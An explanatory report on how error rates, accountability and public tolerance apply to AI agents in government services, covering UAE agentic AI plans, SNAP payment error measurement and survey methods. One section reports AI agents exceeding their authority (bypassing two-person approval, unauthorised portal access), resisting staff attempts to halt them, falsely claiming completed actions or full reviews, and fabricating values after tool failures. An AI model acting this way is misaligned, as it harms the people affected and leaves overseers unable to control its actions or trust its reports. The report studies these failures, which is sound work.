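# Acceptable error rates and accountability for autonomous AI agents in public services

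## What do AI agents do in public services, and what counts as an error?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools or records, without a person directing each step. Governments and health systems have begun to give agents work that officials and clinicians used to do, such as handling claims, updating records and renewing permits. In the United States, Utah has piloted using AI to renew prescriptions, and AI is now used in processing food-assistance applications. Agents will make some errors, as officials do. How many errors the public will accept, and who must answer for them, depends on what counts as an error, which is harder to define for an agent than for the software that public offices have run for decades.

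### One claim, three kinds of automation

Suppose a part-time office cleaner claims help with her rent after her employer cuts her hours. Under fixed-rule automation, a programmer has written the conditions in advance. The program compares her declared earnings with a threshold, applies a formula and prints an amount or a refusal. The same inputs always give the same result, so a wrong result comes from a bad rule or bad data.

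To build a system that scores cases or makes recommendations, developers train a model on past claims. The model then scores the cleaner's claim, for example by estimating an 80% chance that something in it is improper. The score has no effect by itself, because a caseworker sees it, chooses whether to open the file, and makes the decision.

An AI agent starts from a goal, such as settling a claim. It opens the claimant's application, looks up her earnings in the tax agency's database, finds that they don't match what she declared, and writes to her employer. If the office has given it the permissions, it then suspends her payment, updates her record and sends her a letter. No programmer specified that sequence, and the agent may follow a different one for the next claim. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* between older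 systems, which follow set instructions, and "agentic AI" (the term most governments use), which plans its own steps with little or no human input.

An agent acts alone when its action takes effect before any person has reviewed it. Whether this happens depends on how the office sets the agent up. If an official must approve every suspension, the same software only recommends suspensions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 documented incidents and similarly concludes that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it completes between points of human involvement.

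### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the country's government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Computer Weekly describes the plan as one of the boldest public-sector AI commitments in the world. Over those two years the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they put the new standards in place.

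The government's launches so far are more modest. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes four agents, most of which help staff. One supports purchasing teams, another checks data for tax audits, and the "customer happiness" agent finds information for staff who are serving customers. Only the fourth, which manages IT services, seems to be in charge of much itself. In March 2027, the government will open Mira, a more ambitious "concierge" agent, to everyone who uses its services. Mira will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). The Cabinet has also ordered a federal law on AI in health care that will cover liability and patients' rights, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin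 Rashid, approves federal framework*.

It is not obvious what counts toward the 50% target. The April announcement referred to autonomy. According to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. The National's English report on the same meeting has "assistive AI" instead of "Agentic AI". A service could count toward the half whether an agent drafts a permit for an official to sign or issues the permit itself. The target therefore gives little idea of how many decisions will take effect unreviewed.

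In October, Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, said the government had mapped its services and found some tolerance for AI in about 70% of them (Gulf News, *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*). In the other 30%, the risk of a mistake was higher than the government would tolerate. Some document renewals are in the first group, while decisions that affect a person's livelihood are a "red line". Every federal agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions, and if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible.

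Sorting services by what a wrong decision would do to someone is a sensible way to begin, but the categories overlap. For a migrant worker, a work permit is both a document renewal and a livelihood, and work permits are among the first things Mira will handle. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the plan reckless in a commentary and imagine almost this case, in which a worker loses his residency because the system cannot parse his employer's filings. They point to earlier failures such as Robodebt, the Australian scheme that pursued 433,000 welfare recipients over supposed debts, and argue that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person while an agent's can reach thousands before anyone notices. The precedents they cite are rule-based or scoring systems, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. The point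 about scale still applies, at least to errors that an agent repeats in every similar file.

### False denial and false award

A false denial refuses, cuts or delays something a person is entitled to, and a false award grants something a person is not entitled to. Both can happen with rent support, a permit or a prescription. The claimant bears the harm of a false denial, while the loss from a false award usually falls on public funds. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error, which can be badly misleading even with ordinary numbers.

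Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are improper. Its system catches 90% of the improper claims and wrongly flags 5% of the proper ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Proper claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The system classifies 94,900 claims correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%, but only 1,800 of its 6,700 flags (about 27%) are correct. This is because the base rate, the share of claims that are improper, is low. There are 49 proper claims for every improper one, so the system's small error rate on proper claims produces more false flags than there are improper claims. If 20% of claims were improper, the same system would make 18,000 correct flags and 4,000 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be correct. Accuracy is no guide here, because a program that approved every claim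 would be 98% accurate.

Whether it is acceptable for only 27% of flags to be correct depends on what happens to a flagged claim. For a caseworker choosing which files to open, 27% is decent, since only 2% of files picked at random would be improper. If an agent acting alone suspends every flagged claim, it makes 4,900 false denials to stop 1,800 improper payments, and still makes 200 false awards. For nine in ten suspensions to be right at the same catch rate, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of proper claims. The same model may therefore work tolerably well as an adviser but be unfit to act alone.

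The office can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If it demands stronger evidence before a suspension, false denials fall and false awards rise. How much evidence it should demand depends on how bad each error is, so no calculation can settle it.

### How errors build up over steps

The example above treats each claim as one judgement. An agent makes a string of them: it finds the right person, opens the right document, reads the right figure, applies the right rule, and so on. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, and errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that ten steps all go right is

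0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 (ten times) = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, nearly one in five ten-step cases contains an error. With twenty steps, the share of cases without errors drops to 67%. For 98% of ten-step cases to be free of errors, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

The 82% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is convenient but often false. An illegible payslip, for example, may cause errors at several steps in the same case. Errors are then concentrated in fewer cases, and more cases have none. With a 2% error rate at each of ten steps, the share of error-free cases can range from 80%, if no two errors ever fall in the same case, to 98%, if all ten steps always fail together. Correction matters at least as much. If a check corrects half of the errors at each step, the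 share under independence rises from 82% to about 90%. Some errors also make no difference to the outcome, such as a misspelt street name in a letter that still arrives, and are hardly worth counting. The 82% is best treated as a warning against quoting a per-step error rate as if it applied to whole cases.

### Errors peculiar to agents

An agent can also go wrong in ways that have no real counterpart in a scoring system, because a scoring system takes no actions. One is exceeding its authority. In Wang and colleagues' collection of 695 incidents, the most common failure, with 261 cases, was an agent reaching further or doing more than the user had asked. In 91 of those, the agent was working with high autonomy. The counts come from public incident databases, so they show what people reported, not how often agents fail. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access,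 got past a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service offline for about thirteen hours. An agent that runs under a senior official's login could bypass a benefit office's two-signature rule in the same way. Another agent, testing what a booking system would let it do, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put the person back. An agent from outside government can also exceed its authority on a government system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching public medical spending.

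Acting on an out-of-date record is an error that is harder to notice. Suppose the tax database still shows the cleaner's old hours. The agent reads last quarter's earnings, suspends her payment and copies the figure into her housing file, where another agency's agent finds it next month. Every step works as designed. In April the UAE Cabinet made digital records the official source of core data and adopted the principle of collecting data once and sharing it across agencies, according to the Dubai Media Office. This spares people from filing the same document with several offices, but it can also spread an out-of-date entry to all of them.

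An agent can also fail to hand a case over to an official. Under a scoring system, a person already has the file, but with an agent, somebody has to design the point at which it stops and passes the case on. Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop an agent or transfer control to a human failed. In one, an Australian telecommunications company's agent kept sending out technicians in error while staff tried to halt it. In a claims office, an agent might similarly keep asking the cleaner for a payslip she has already supplied.

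Agents also sometimes report success falsely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents told customers in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with what the database showed. In 616 of them, the agent said it had completed an action, such as a refund, when it had not. These false successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani is cautious about attributing the difference to this check, since only one of the three settings allowed it. The models date from around the end of 2025, and better ones have since replaced them.

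Newer models still have this problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files small enough for the model to take in whole. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final answer misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The files were software code, mathematical proofs and planning notes, so applying the result to benefit claims requires some extrapolation, though it seems fairly little, because a claims officer also has to start by reading the whole file.

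Whoever sets up an agent can prevent some of these errors. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) deals with agents that state a value their tool never returned, such as an income figure after a failed database query. Agents that received a plain notice of the failure reported it honestly, and adding one sentence to the instructions that named a failure state cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold. If an agent falsely tells a claimant that her claim has gone through, she waits instead of appealing, as she could after a refusal. The delay is in effect a false denial that nobody at the office knows about.

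### What an error rate has to specify

An error rate is the share of decisions or actions that are wrong when judged against a reference standard, which is whatever the evaluator treats as the right answer. In the case of the cleaner's suspended payment, the agent was correct according to the tax record but made a false denial according to her actual earnings. An expert panel or a full re-examination of the file would probably catch the mistake, but either costs more than counting successful appeals, which leaves out everyone who didn't appeal. If the standard is officials' past decisions, an agent that corrects an official's mistake is marked down for it. An office can't simply ask a second AI model to judge, either. Advani tested five models as judges of whether the customer-service agents had succeeded, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

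The denominator, the total that the errors are a share of, can change the impression just as much. The 616 false successes are 36% of the 1,730 failed conversations but 6% of all 9,876. An engineer can use the 36% figure to see how the agent tends to fail, while a member of the public who wants to know how likely this is to happen to her needs the 6% figure. Similarly, the 4,900 wrongly flagged claims are 5% of proper claims but 73% of flags. A supplier will naturally prefer the 5% figure, but the 73% figure is more useful to a claimant whose payment has just stopped.

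One of the UAE's own targets is hard to interpret without these details. The November strategy aims to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%, but the WAM announcement gives no reference standard or denominator for the figure. A service that is already right 95% of the time cannot become 90% more accurate, so the target may mean 90% fewer errors. This reading is a guess, but it would cut the service's error rate from 5% to 0.5%.

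Agencies also need to measure how severe errors are. One agent might wrongly delay 4,900 payments by two days each, while another wrongly stops 200 payments for ninety days each. The second agent makes far fewer errors but causes nearly twice as many days without money, 18,000 against 9,800. Those days fall on 200 households, some of which will miss several months' rent.

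## How often do human officials and clinicians get it wrong?

The human baseline is the error rate of the officials or clinicians who do the same task now. An agent that wrongly stops 5% of payments is an improvement if officials wrongly stop 10%, but much worse than officials who wrongly stop 1%. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million people buy groceries, is a useful case because reviewers routinely re-examine tens of thousands of finished files a year. A great deal of money now depends on what they find.

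### How reviewers measure SNAP errors

The federal government has always paid for SNAP benefits in full, while the states decide who gets them and how much. Each month, every state agency draws a random sample of households receiving benefits. A reviewer checks each household's circumstances against several sources, interviews the household and works out what the benefit should have been. Together, the states review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of those again, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. USDA uses both sets of findings in a regression to estimate each state's official error rate. The national rate is an average of the state rates, weighted by how much each state issues in benefits.

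The result is a share of dollars, not of cases:

payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits issued.

Overpayments and underpayments don't cancel out, so paying one household $100 too much and another $100 too little counts as $200 of error. USDA ignores errors up to a monthly threshold, which it says was $57 for fiscal year 2025 and is $58 for 2026. If a household due $300 receives $350, the error doesn't count. If it receives $360, the whole $60 counts.

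Suppose reviewers sample 100 households that are each due $200. Five got $100 too much, three got $50 too much and two got $80 too little. The three $50 errors fall within the tolerance and aren't counted. That leaves $660 of error in $20,490 of benefits, a payment error rate of 3.2%, although ten of the households received the wrong amount.

USDA (2026) announced in June that the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or about $10.1 billion. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) divides this into overpayments of 9.28% and underpayments of 1.33%. Bergh and Rosenbaum work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank that campaigns against the new penalties, but the rates are USDA's. State rates ranged from 2.47% in South Dakota to 23.15% in Alaska, with Texas at 9.34% and California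 at 10.93%.

The share of cases with a mistake can be far higher than the official error rate. *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy* (Thorn, Baier and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by USDA, counted cases with an error of any size and found 470 among the 984 reviewed in Rhode Island's 2023 sample, or 48%. The state's official rate two years later was 12.42%. The official rate would be a badly misleading guide to whether an agent gets more cases right than Rhode Island's officials do.

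Some of these errors are not the officials' own, such as when a household forgets to report a change in its income. In fiscal 2023, state agencies were at fault for more than half of the dollars overpaid, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum. If that held in 2025, agencies overpaid by at least 4.6% of benefits. The agencies' share includes mistakes in the states' software as well as human error. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, points out that a case can also be correct on the day an official approves it and count as an error later.

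Officials probably made more food stamp errors in 2013 than anyone recorded, so some of the apparent rise since then is better measurement. Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026) contrasts the present rate with 3.2% in 2013 and blames states' weak financial incentives. But before 2016 many states departed from the federal review handbook, according to Thorn and colleagues, and USDA published no rates for fiscal 2016. When it resumed, the rates were much higher. The Justice Department later settled False Claims Act cases over review results with at least eight state agencies and a consultant.

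### What the 2025 law charges for errors

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed in July 2025, makes states pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more, starting on 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028. Public Consulting Group's *PCG Summary* (2025) sets out the error-rate bands, and Bergh and Rosenbaum count the states in each.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in the band, fiscal 2025 |
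|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% or more | 15% | 19, of which 6 have a delay |

For fiscal 2028, a state may choose between its 2025 and 2026 error rates. After that, the rate from three years earlier applies. States whose 2025 rate was at least 13.33% pay nothing until fiscal 2029, and a 2026 rate that high would delay payment until fiscal 2030. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate the total bill for fiscal 2028 at roughly $9 billion.

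Because the charge rises in steps, small differences in the error rate can be expensive. Nebraska, at 5.90%, owes nothing, but another tenth of a point would cost it about $20 million a year. Michigan, at 9.89%, is just below the top band, which would raise its bill from about $300 million to about $450 million. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in one year and may owe about $100 million in fiscal 2028, though it would have owed nothing that year if its rate had not improved.

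### The errors that carry no penalty

The payment error rate is based on a sample of households that receive benefits, so it leaves out families the state wrongly denied. Reviewers check a separate sample of denied and closed cases to calculate the "case and procedural error rate". Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that wrongful denials carry no penalty comparable to the one for payment errors.

This second rate was 43.81% nationally in fiscal 2024, ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). The national rate was 34.01% in 2019. The rate includes procedural faults in cases where the refusal itself may have been right, and the published figure doesn't show how much of the 44% is false denials.

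A state can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In fiscal 2024, Utah had a payment error rate of 5.74%, among the lowest in the country, but a case and procedural error rate of 67.15%. Massachusetts had a payment error rate of 14.1% and a case and procedural error rate of 21.08%. The law favors Utah because it rewards low payment error rates.

*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute analysis, concludes that this gives a state reason to enrol a household only if the error it expects to make, as a share of the household's benefit, is below the state's current error rate. For example, a state with a 9% error rate might expect to get the benefit wrong by 20% for an applicant like the office cleaner with irregular hours. Enrolling her would raise the state's rate, while refusing her would bring no penalty, even if she is entitled to help.

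Whether states act on this incentive is less clear. SNAP caseloads fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026 even as unemployment edged up, but the same law tightened the work and immigration rules, which would have cut caseloads anyway. Nevada now asks for proof of rent and utility costs and reviews eligibility twice a year instead of once, according to The Nevada Independent. Checks like these catch errors, but they also cut off eligible people who can't keep up with the paperwork. Reason argues that the penalties are working, and cites a survey in which states reported spending more on training, quality checks and technology. New Jersey's improvement is weak evidence for that view, because the 2025 rates mostly reflect decisions states made before the law passed. The case and procedural error rates for 2026 will be a better test, since wrongful refusals should raise them.

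### The AI systems states are buying

Several states have turned to AI to lower their error rates. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a Newsweek article by Blake that draws on reporting by Proof News, lists the main purchases. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that gives each case a risk score, and West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. Michigan uses a tool called MiCARA to check for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions. These systems are therefore advisory, and their record is only indirect evidence about agents that act alone.

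A state can have a financial reason to buy such a system without much proof that it works. Nevada's error rate was 6.22%, and missing the 6% line would cost it about $50 million a year, so a million-dollar system is worth buying if it has even a one-in-twenty chance of getting the state under the line. SAS says its system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada pays out about $83 million a month, so this would lower the error rate by about 0.16 percentage points if all of it counted, which is less than the reduction of just over 0.22 points that Nevada needs.

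Michigan's results are less impressive, though a state official called its tool, MiCARA, "a massive improvement". In three months MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or about $9 a review. At its 2025 error rate, Michigan makes roughly $74 million of payment errors in that time. The $150,000 is about 0.2% of that, or perhaps 2.4% if every error would otherwise have continued for a year.

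Neither result shows how often the systems flag a correct case. Michigan has not disclosed MiCARA's rate of false flags, while Nevada says its system has led to no wrongful denials or delays. In the summer, the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch requested records on the state's tool, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Michigan has particular reason to be careful because its earlier unemployment-fraud system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in two years. The state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud.

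More is known about the simpler tools that came before. Thorn and colleagues found fifteen state agencies that used a tool, often just a checklist, to pick out risky cases. Only one had used machine learning to develop its tool. The researchers applied three states' criteria to cases that reviewers had already checked, and the last two rows of this table are calculated from their counts.

| | Kansas | Missouri | Rhode Island |
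|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with an error | 81 of 959 | 332 of 869 | 470 of 984 |
| Share of those that the tool flagged | 16% | 32% | 86% |
| Share of all cases that the tool flagged | 6% | 18% | 90% |
| Share of flagged cases with an error | 23% | 68% | 46% |

Missouri's tool misses two-thirds of the errors, but its flags are worth following up because 68% of flagged cases have an error, compared with 38% of all cases. Rhode Island's tool performs worst, despite catching the largest share of errors (86%), because it flags nearly every case. A reviewer who picked 90% of the cases at random would catch about 90% of the errors. However, the data lacked one of the tool's six criteria, and the count included errors of any size, so the tool may be better at finding large ones.

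A tool that catches errors in old files may not lower a state's error rate. The study could test for this effect only in Minnesota, which began using a tool in 2016. Minnesota's error rate fell by 1.4 percentage points compared with six agencies that had no tool. But it did not pass a second test, which required eight consecutive quarters below the median, because it had only three. Thorn and colleagues treat the question as open.

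### Disability appeals and X-rays

SNAP's headline rate combines officials' mistakes with claimants', but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reports them separately. For the year to March 2025, it estimated that it had overpaid by 3.3% of benefit spending. It attributed about 0.4 percentage points of that to official error and the rest to fraud and claimants' mistakes. These figures don't show that British officials are more careful than American ones, because much of the British spending is on the state pension, which is far simpler to get right than a benefit that changes with monthly earnings.

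Appeals seem to show a much higher error rate. For years, British claimants have won well over half of tribunal hearings about Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for adults of working age. But people who appeal are not a random sample, so their success rate doesn't measure how often officials are wrong overall. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 60 win. The overturn rate is 60%. If the tribunal is always right, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, because nobody has reviewed the 900 cases that weren't appealed. Some of those people had no case, and others were too ill or too discouraged to go on. A tribunal may also hear evidence that the official never had, in which case the decision was wrong but the official was not careless.

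Error in medical imaging is usually measured by comparing a clinician's reading of an image with an expert's. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023), which includes a poll of a Copenhagen hospital's radiology department on that question, cites error rates of 3–6% for general radiographs and 10–14% for judging whether a knee X-ray shows osteoarthritis. The 3–6% range comes from a 1999 paper on how experienced readers of emergency X-rays differ. The hospital's own AI system for knees had an error rate of 13% in an outside test, which is within the human range for knee X-rays.

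A comparison with expert readings is only as reliable as those readings. Experts sometimes reach different conclusions from the same knee X-ray, and radiologists still debate whether the diagnostic criteria capture the disease properly. A flawless reader would be marked wrong wherever the expert was wrong, while a system trained to imitate the expert could score better by copying the expert's mistakes.

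### Scattered errors and repeated ones

Two equal error rates can affect people quite differently. Suppose a hundred caseworkers each get 10% of claims wrong for different reasons, such as misreading payslips or being tired on Fridays. A claimant wrongly refused by one has a fair chance of a different answer from the next. If a single system also gets 10% wrong, and that 10% is everyone who is paid fortnightly, those people will get the same wrong answer each time they apply. Lenskjold and colleagues make the same observation about medical AI that its maker has "locked", or fixed in its approved form, which reads a given X-ray identically on its first day and its hundredth. Fatigue also doesn't affect it, and a repeated error is easier to spot in the data and to correct everywhere at once.

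Officials' errors vary more than agents' errors do, but people often exaggerate the difference. Officials share errors too, because they share instructions. In late 2025 USDA gave states incomplete guidance on new rules about immigrants' eligibility, and some states that relied on it cut off people still entitled to food assistance, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*. Agents may also be less consistent than locked X-ray-reading software, since an agent can take different steps on the same file from one run to the next. An office can measure both kinds of variation by giving the same sample of files to several officials and running the agent on each file several times. The most worrying cases are claimants whom the agent refuses on every run but most of the officials would have approved.

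## How do researchers measure how much error people will accept?

An agent can make fewer errors than the officials it replaces and still make more than people will accept. Error tolerance is the highest error rate a person will accept, as shown by what they say or choose. Researchers try to measure it by asking people for a number, having them rate trade-offs, running conjoint experiments, or letting them discuss a system after learning about it. Most of these studies concern AI that predicts or recommends, so applying their results to agents involves some guesswork.

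### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask people for the highest error rate they would accept. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, had interviewers ask Germans how many of 100 insolvent people, at most, a credit agency could mistakenly rate as solvent. This wording specifies the kind of error and the denominator. For rent support, the equivalent question is how many of 100 entitled claimants, at most, an agent could wrongly refuse. If the question only mentions "mistakes", one respondent may picture a false denial and another a false award.

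When a survey asks people what error rate they would accept, an office can compare their answers directly with the rate its agent achieves. But respondents can give a low answer, even "none", without having to wait longer for their money or pay more tax.

People also tend to rate everything as important when they don't have to make trade-offs. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, which isn't about AI, doctors rated seven considerations directly, and safety for the fetus received 15.6% of the total weight, about the same as the others. When the researchers inferred the weights from choices between hypothetical prescriptions, safety received 71%. Some of that 71% may reflect how dangerous the riskiest option looked, but the gap is very large.

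The order of the questions matters too, because people tend to adjust from whatever number they have just thought of, which is called anchoring. Lenskjold and colleagues asked their radiology staff what error rate they would accept from human readers of knee X-rays, and then what rate they would accept from AI, so the first answer could have anchored the second. A single extreme answer can also distort the average in a small poll. One of the 45 respondents said an 80% error rate was acceptable for AI. The researchers excluded this answer, which would have raised the average for AI by about a quarter. Reporting the median would have largely avoided the problem.

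Some surveys ask for a relative standard instead. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* asked specialists how an AI system's errors should compare with those of the average specialist or the best one. This is probably easier to answer than a question asking for a percentage, but it yields an error rate only if someone has measured how often the specialists make errors.

### Rating trade-offs

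In a second method, people consider a benefit along with its drawback and mark a point on a scale. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* used a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody can explain to a completely explainable one that is never accurate. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, used a scale from 0 (definitely wanting a public servant to handle a claim) to 100 (definitely wanting the AI program). They varied how much faster the AI was and how many more false denials it made. Researchers can use such ratings to estimate how many extra errors would cancel out the appeal of a faster decision.

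Each person can rate dozens of combinations in a few minutes. However, two people with the same opinion may give different ratings, such as 60 and 75, and neither has to act on their rating. Seeing many versions in a row also draws attention to whatever changes between them. The researchers who used sliders worried about this, so they repeated their study with 1,344 Americans who each saw only one version of each application.

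Percentages in survey questions can be ambiguous. In two of their experiments, Dong and colleagues described the AI as making, for example, 5% more false rejections than public servants, without giving the public servants' rate. If public servants wrongly reject 30% of claims, "5% more" could mean 35% (an absolute increase of five percentage points) or 31.5% (a relative increase). A respondent who read it as a relative increase accepted a much smaller rise than the researchers assumed in their analysis. In their third experiment, they avoided this problem by printing the resulting rate next to each percentage.

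### Conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, people rank or choose between options whose features vary, and researchers work out how much each feature influenced their answers. When people choose rather than rank, this is called a discrete choice experiment. Respondents have to give up some features to get others, but they never have to name an error rate or say how much they care about errors.

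The calculation uses utility scores, which measure how desirable something is. Each level of each feature, such as a 5% error rate, gets a score, and an option's utility is the sum of the scores of its levels. Only differences between scores mean anything. In the standard model, the logit, the probability that someone chooses option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)),

where U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two options. If they are equal, the probability is 50%.

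Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose between pairs of screening programs. In a statistical model of their choices, having AI alone read the mammogram scored 1.153 lower than having two specialists read it with access to the AI's results. Based on that difference, an estimated 76% of people would choose the specialists if the programs were otherwise identical.

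Dividing one score by another gives the rate at which people trade one feature for another. Replacing one of the two specialists with AI cost 0.300, and each day of waiting for results cost 0.030:

0.300 ÷ 0.030 = 10 days.

On average, respondents would accept the replacement if their results came ten days sooner. For AI alone, Pearce and colleagues estimate that results would have to come 39 days sooner. Australians now wait only about 14 days, so no speed-up could be enough. The 39-day estimate is also an extrapolation, because the waits in the experiment ranged from two days to two weeks.

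Many researchers instead report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced to political science in 2014. The AMCE measures how much changing one feature changes the probability that people choose an option, averaged over all other features. Suppose people choose between pairs of agents that handle rent-support claims, and the agents differ only in speed and in how many entitled claimants they refuse. The table shows how often people choose each kind of agent.

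| | Decides in one week | Decides in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 2% of entitled claimants | 75% | 55% |
| Refuses 10% of entitled claimants | 40% | 30% |

Raising the error rate from 2% to 10% lowers the share by 35 percentage points for the fast agent and by 25 for the slow one. The AMCE of the higher error rate is the average, −30 points. Deciding in one week rather than four raises the share by 20 points when the error rate is 2% and by 10 when it is 10%, so its AMCE is +15. These averages don't show that speed matters twice as much when the agent is accurate, or how people differ. An AMCE of −30 could mean that nearly everyone minds the errors somewhat, or that 60% of people decide on errors alone and the others ignore them.

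Researchers can misstate an AMCE by reporting percentage points as a percentage. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) found an AMCE of 0.184 for having a clinician present, and reported that patients were 18.4% more likely to choose such a visit. The difference is 18.4 percentage points. With half of the visits including a clinician, people would have chosen about 59% of those and 41% of the rest, making them roughly 45% more likely to choose a visit with a clinician.

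A conjoint experiment can show that people prefer a 5% error rate to a 10% one and what they would give up to get it. To find out whether they would accept either rate, researchers must also let them refuse both. Pearce and colleagues therefore asked respondents after each choice whether they would still go for screening if the program they chose were introduced. 57% always said yes, and 12% never did.

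### How patients with macular disease ranked their options

Macular disease damages the central part of the retina, and many patients need regular scans to show when they need treatment again. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, invited readers of a British charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of making that decision. The options varied in who read the scan first, the error rate, the time to a result, and whether there was a second reader. There are 54 possible combinations, but 13 are enough to estimate each feature's effect on the rankings if the features act independently. When an AI reads the scan, it makes a single judgement and isn't an agent, but it comes close to acting alone if there is no second reader.

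The importance of a feature is the gap between its best and worst levels, as a share of the gaps for all features:

importance = range of the feature's utility scores ÷ sum of the ranges of all features.

The table shows the average scores of the 181 people who finished. The fourth column shows the result of applying the formula to those averages. For the last column, Clinton and colleagues calculated importance for each person separately and averaged the results.

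| Feature | Average utility scores | Range | Importance from average scores | Average of individual importances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | human 0.012, AI −0.012 | 0.024 | 0.5% | 10.9% |
| Error rate | 5%: 0.860, 10%: 0.069, 20%: −0.930 | 1.790 | 36.8% | 34.4% |
| Time to result | one day 0.197, two days 0.099, four days −0.296 | 0.493 | 10.1% | 21.1% |
| Second reader | human 0.901, AI 0.744, none −1.650 | 2.551 | 52.5% | 33.6% |

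One method gives an importance of 0.5% to whether a human or an AI reads the scan first, and the other gives 10.9%. The 0.5% is probably too low, because opposing preferences cancel out when averaged. Sawtooth Software's *best practices for calculating importance scores* gives the example of a survey in which half of the respondents love Coke and half love Pepsi. The two brands have equal average scores, so brand seems not to matter, even though it matters a great deal to every respondent.

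On the other hand, 10.9% is probably too high. Importance is calculated from a range, which can't be negative, so random error in a person's ranking tends to add to the importance of a feature she doesn't care about. A patient who is indifferent between human and AI readers, but ranks 13 options a little carelessly, will appear to favor one or the other by chance, and either apparent preference counts as importance. Ranking 13 options is hard, especially with poor eyesight, and seven people complained about it in their comments. The true figure is likely to be between the two.

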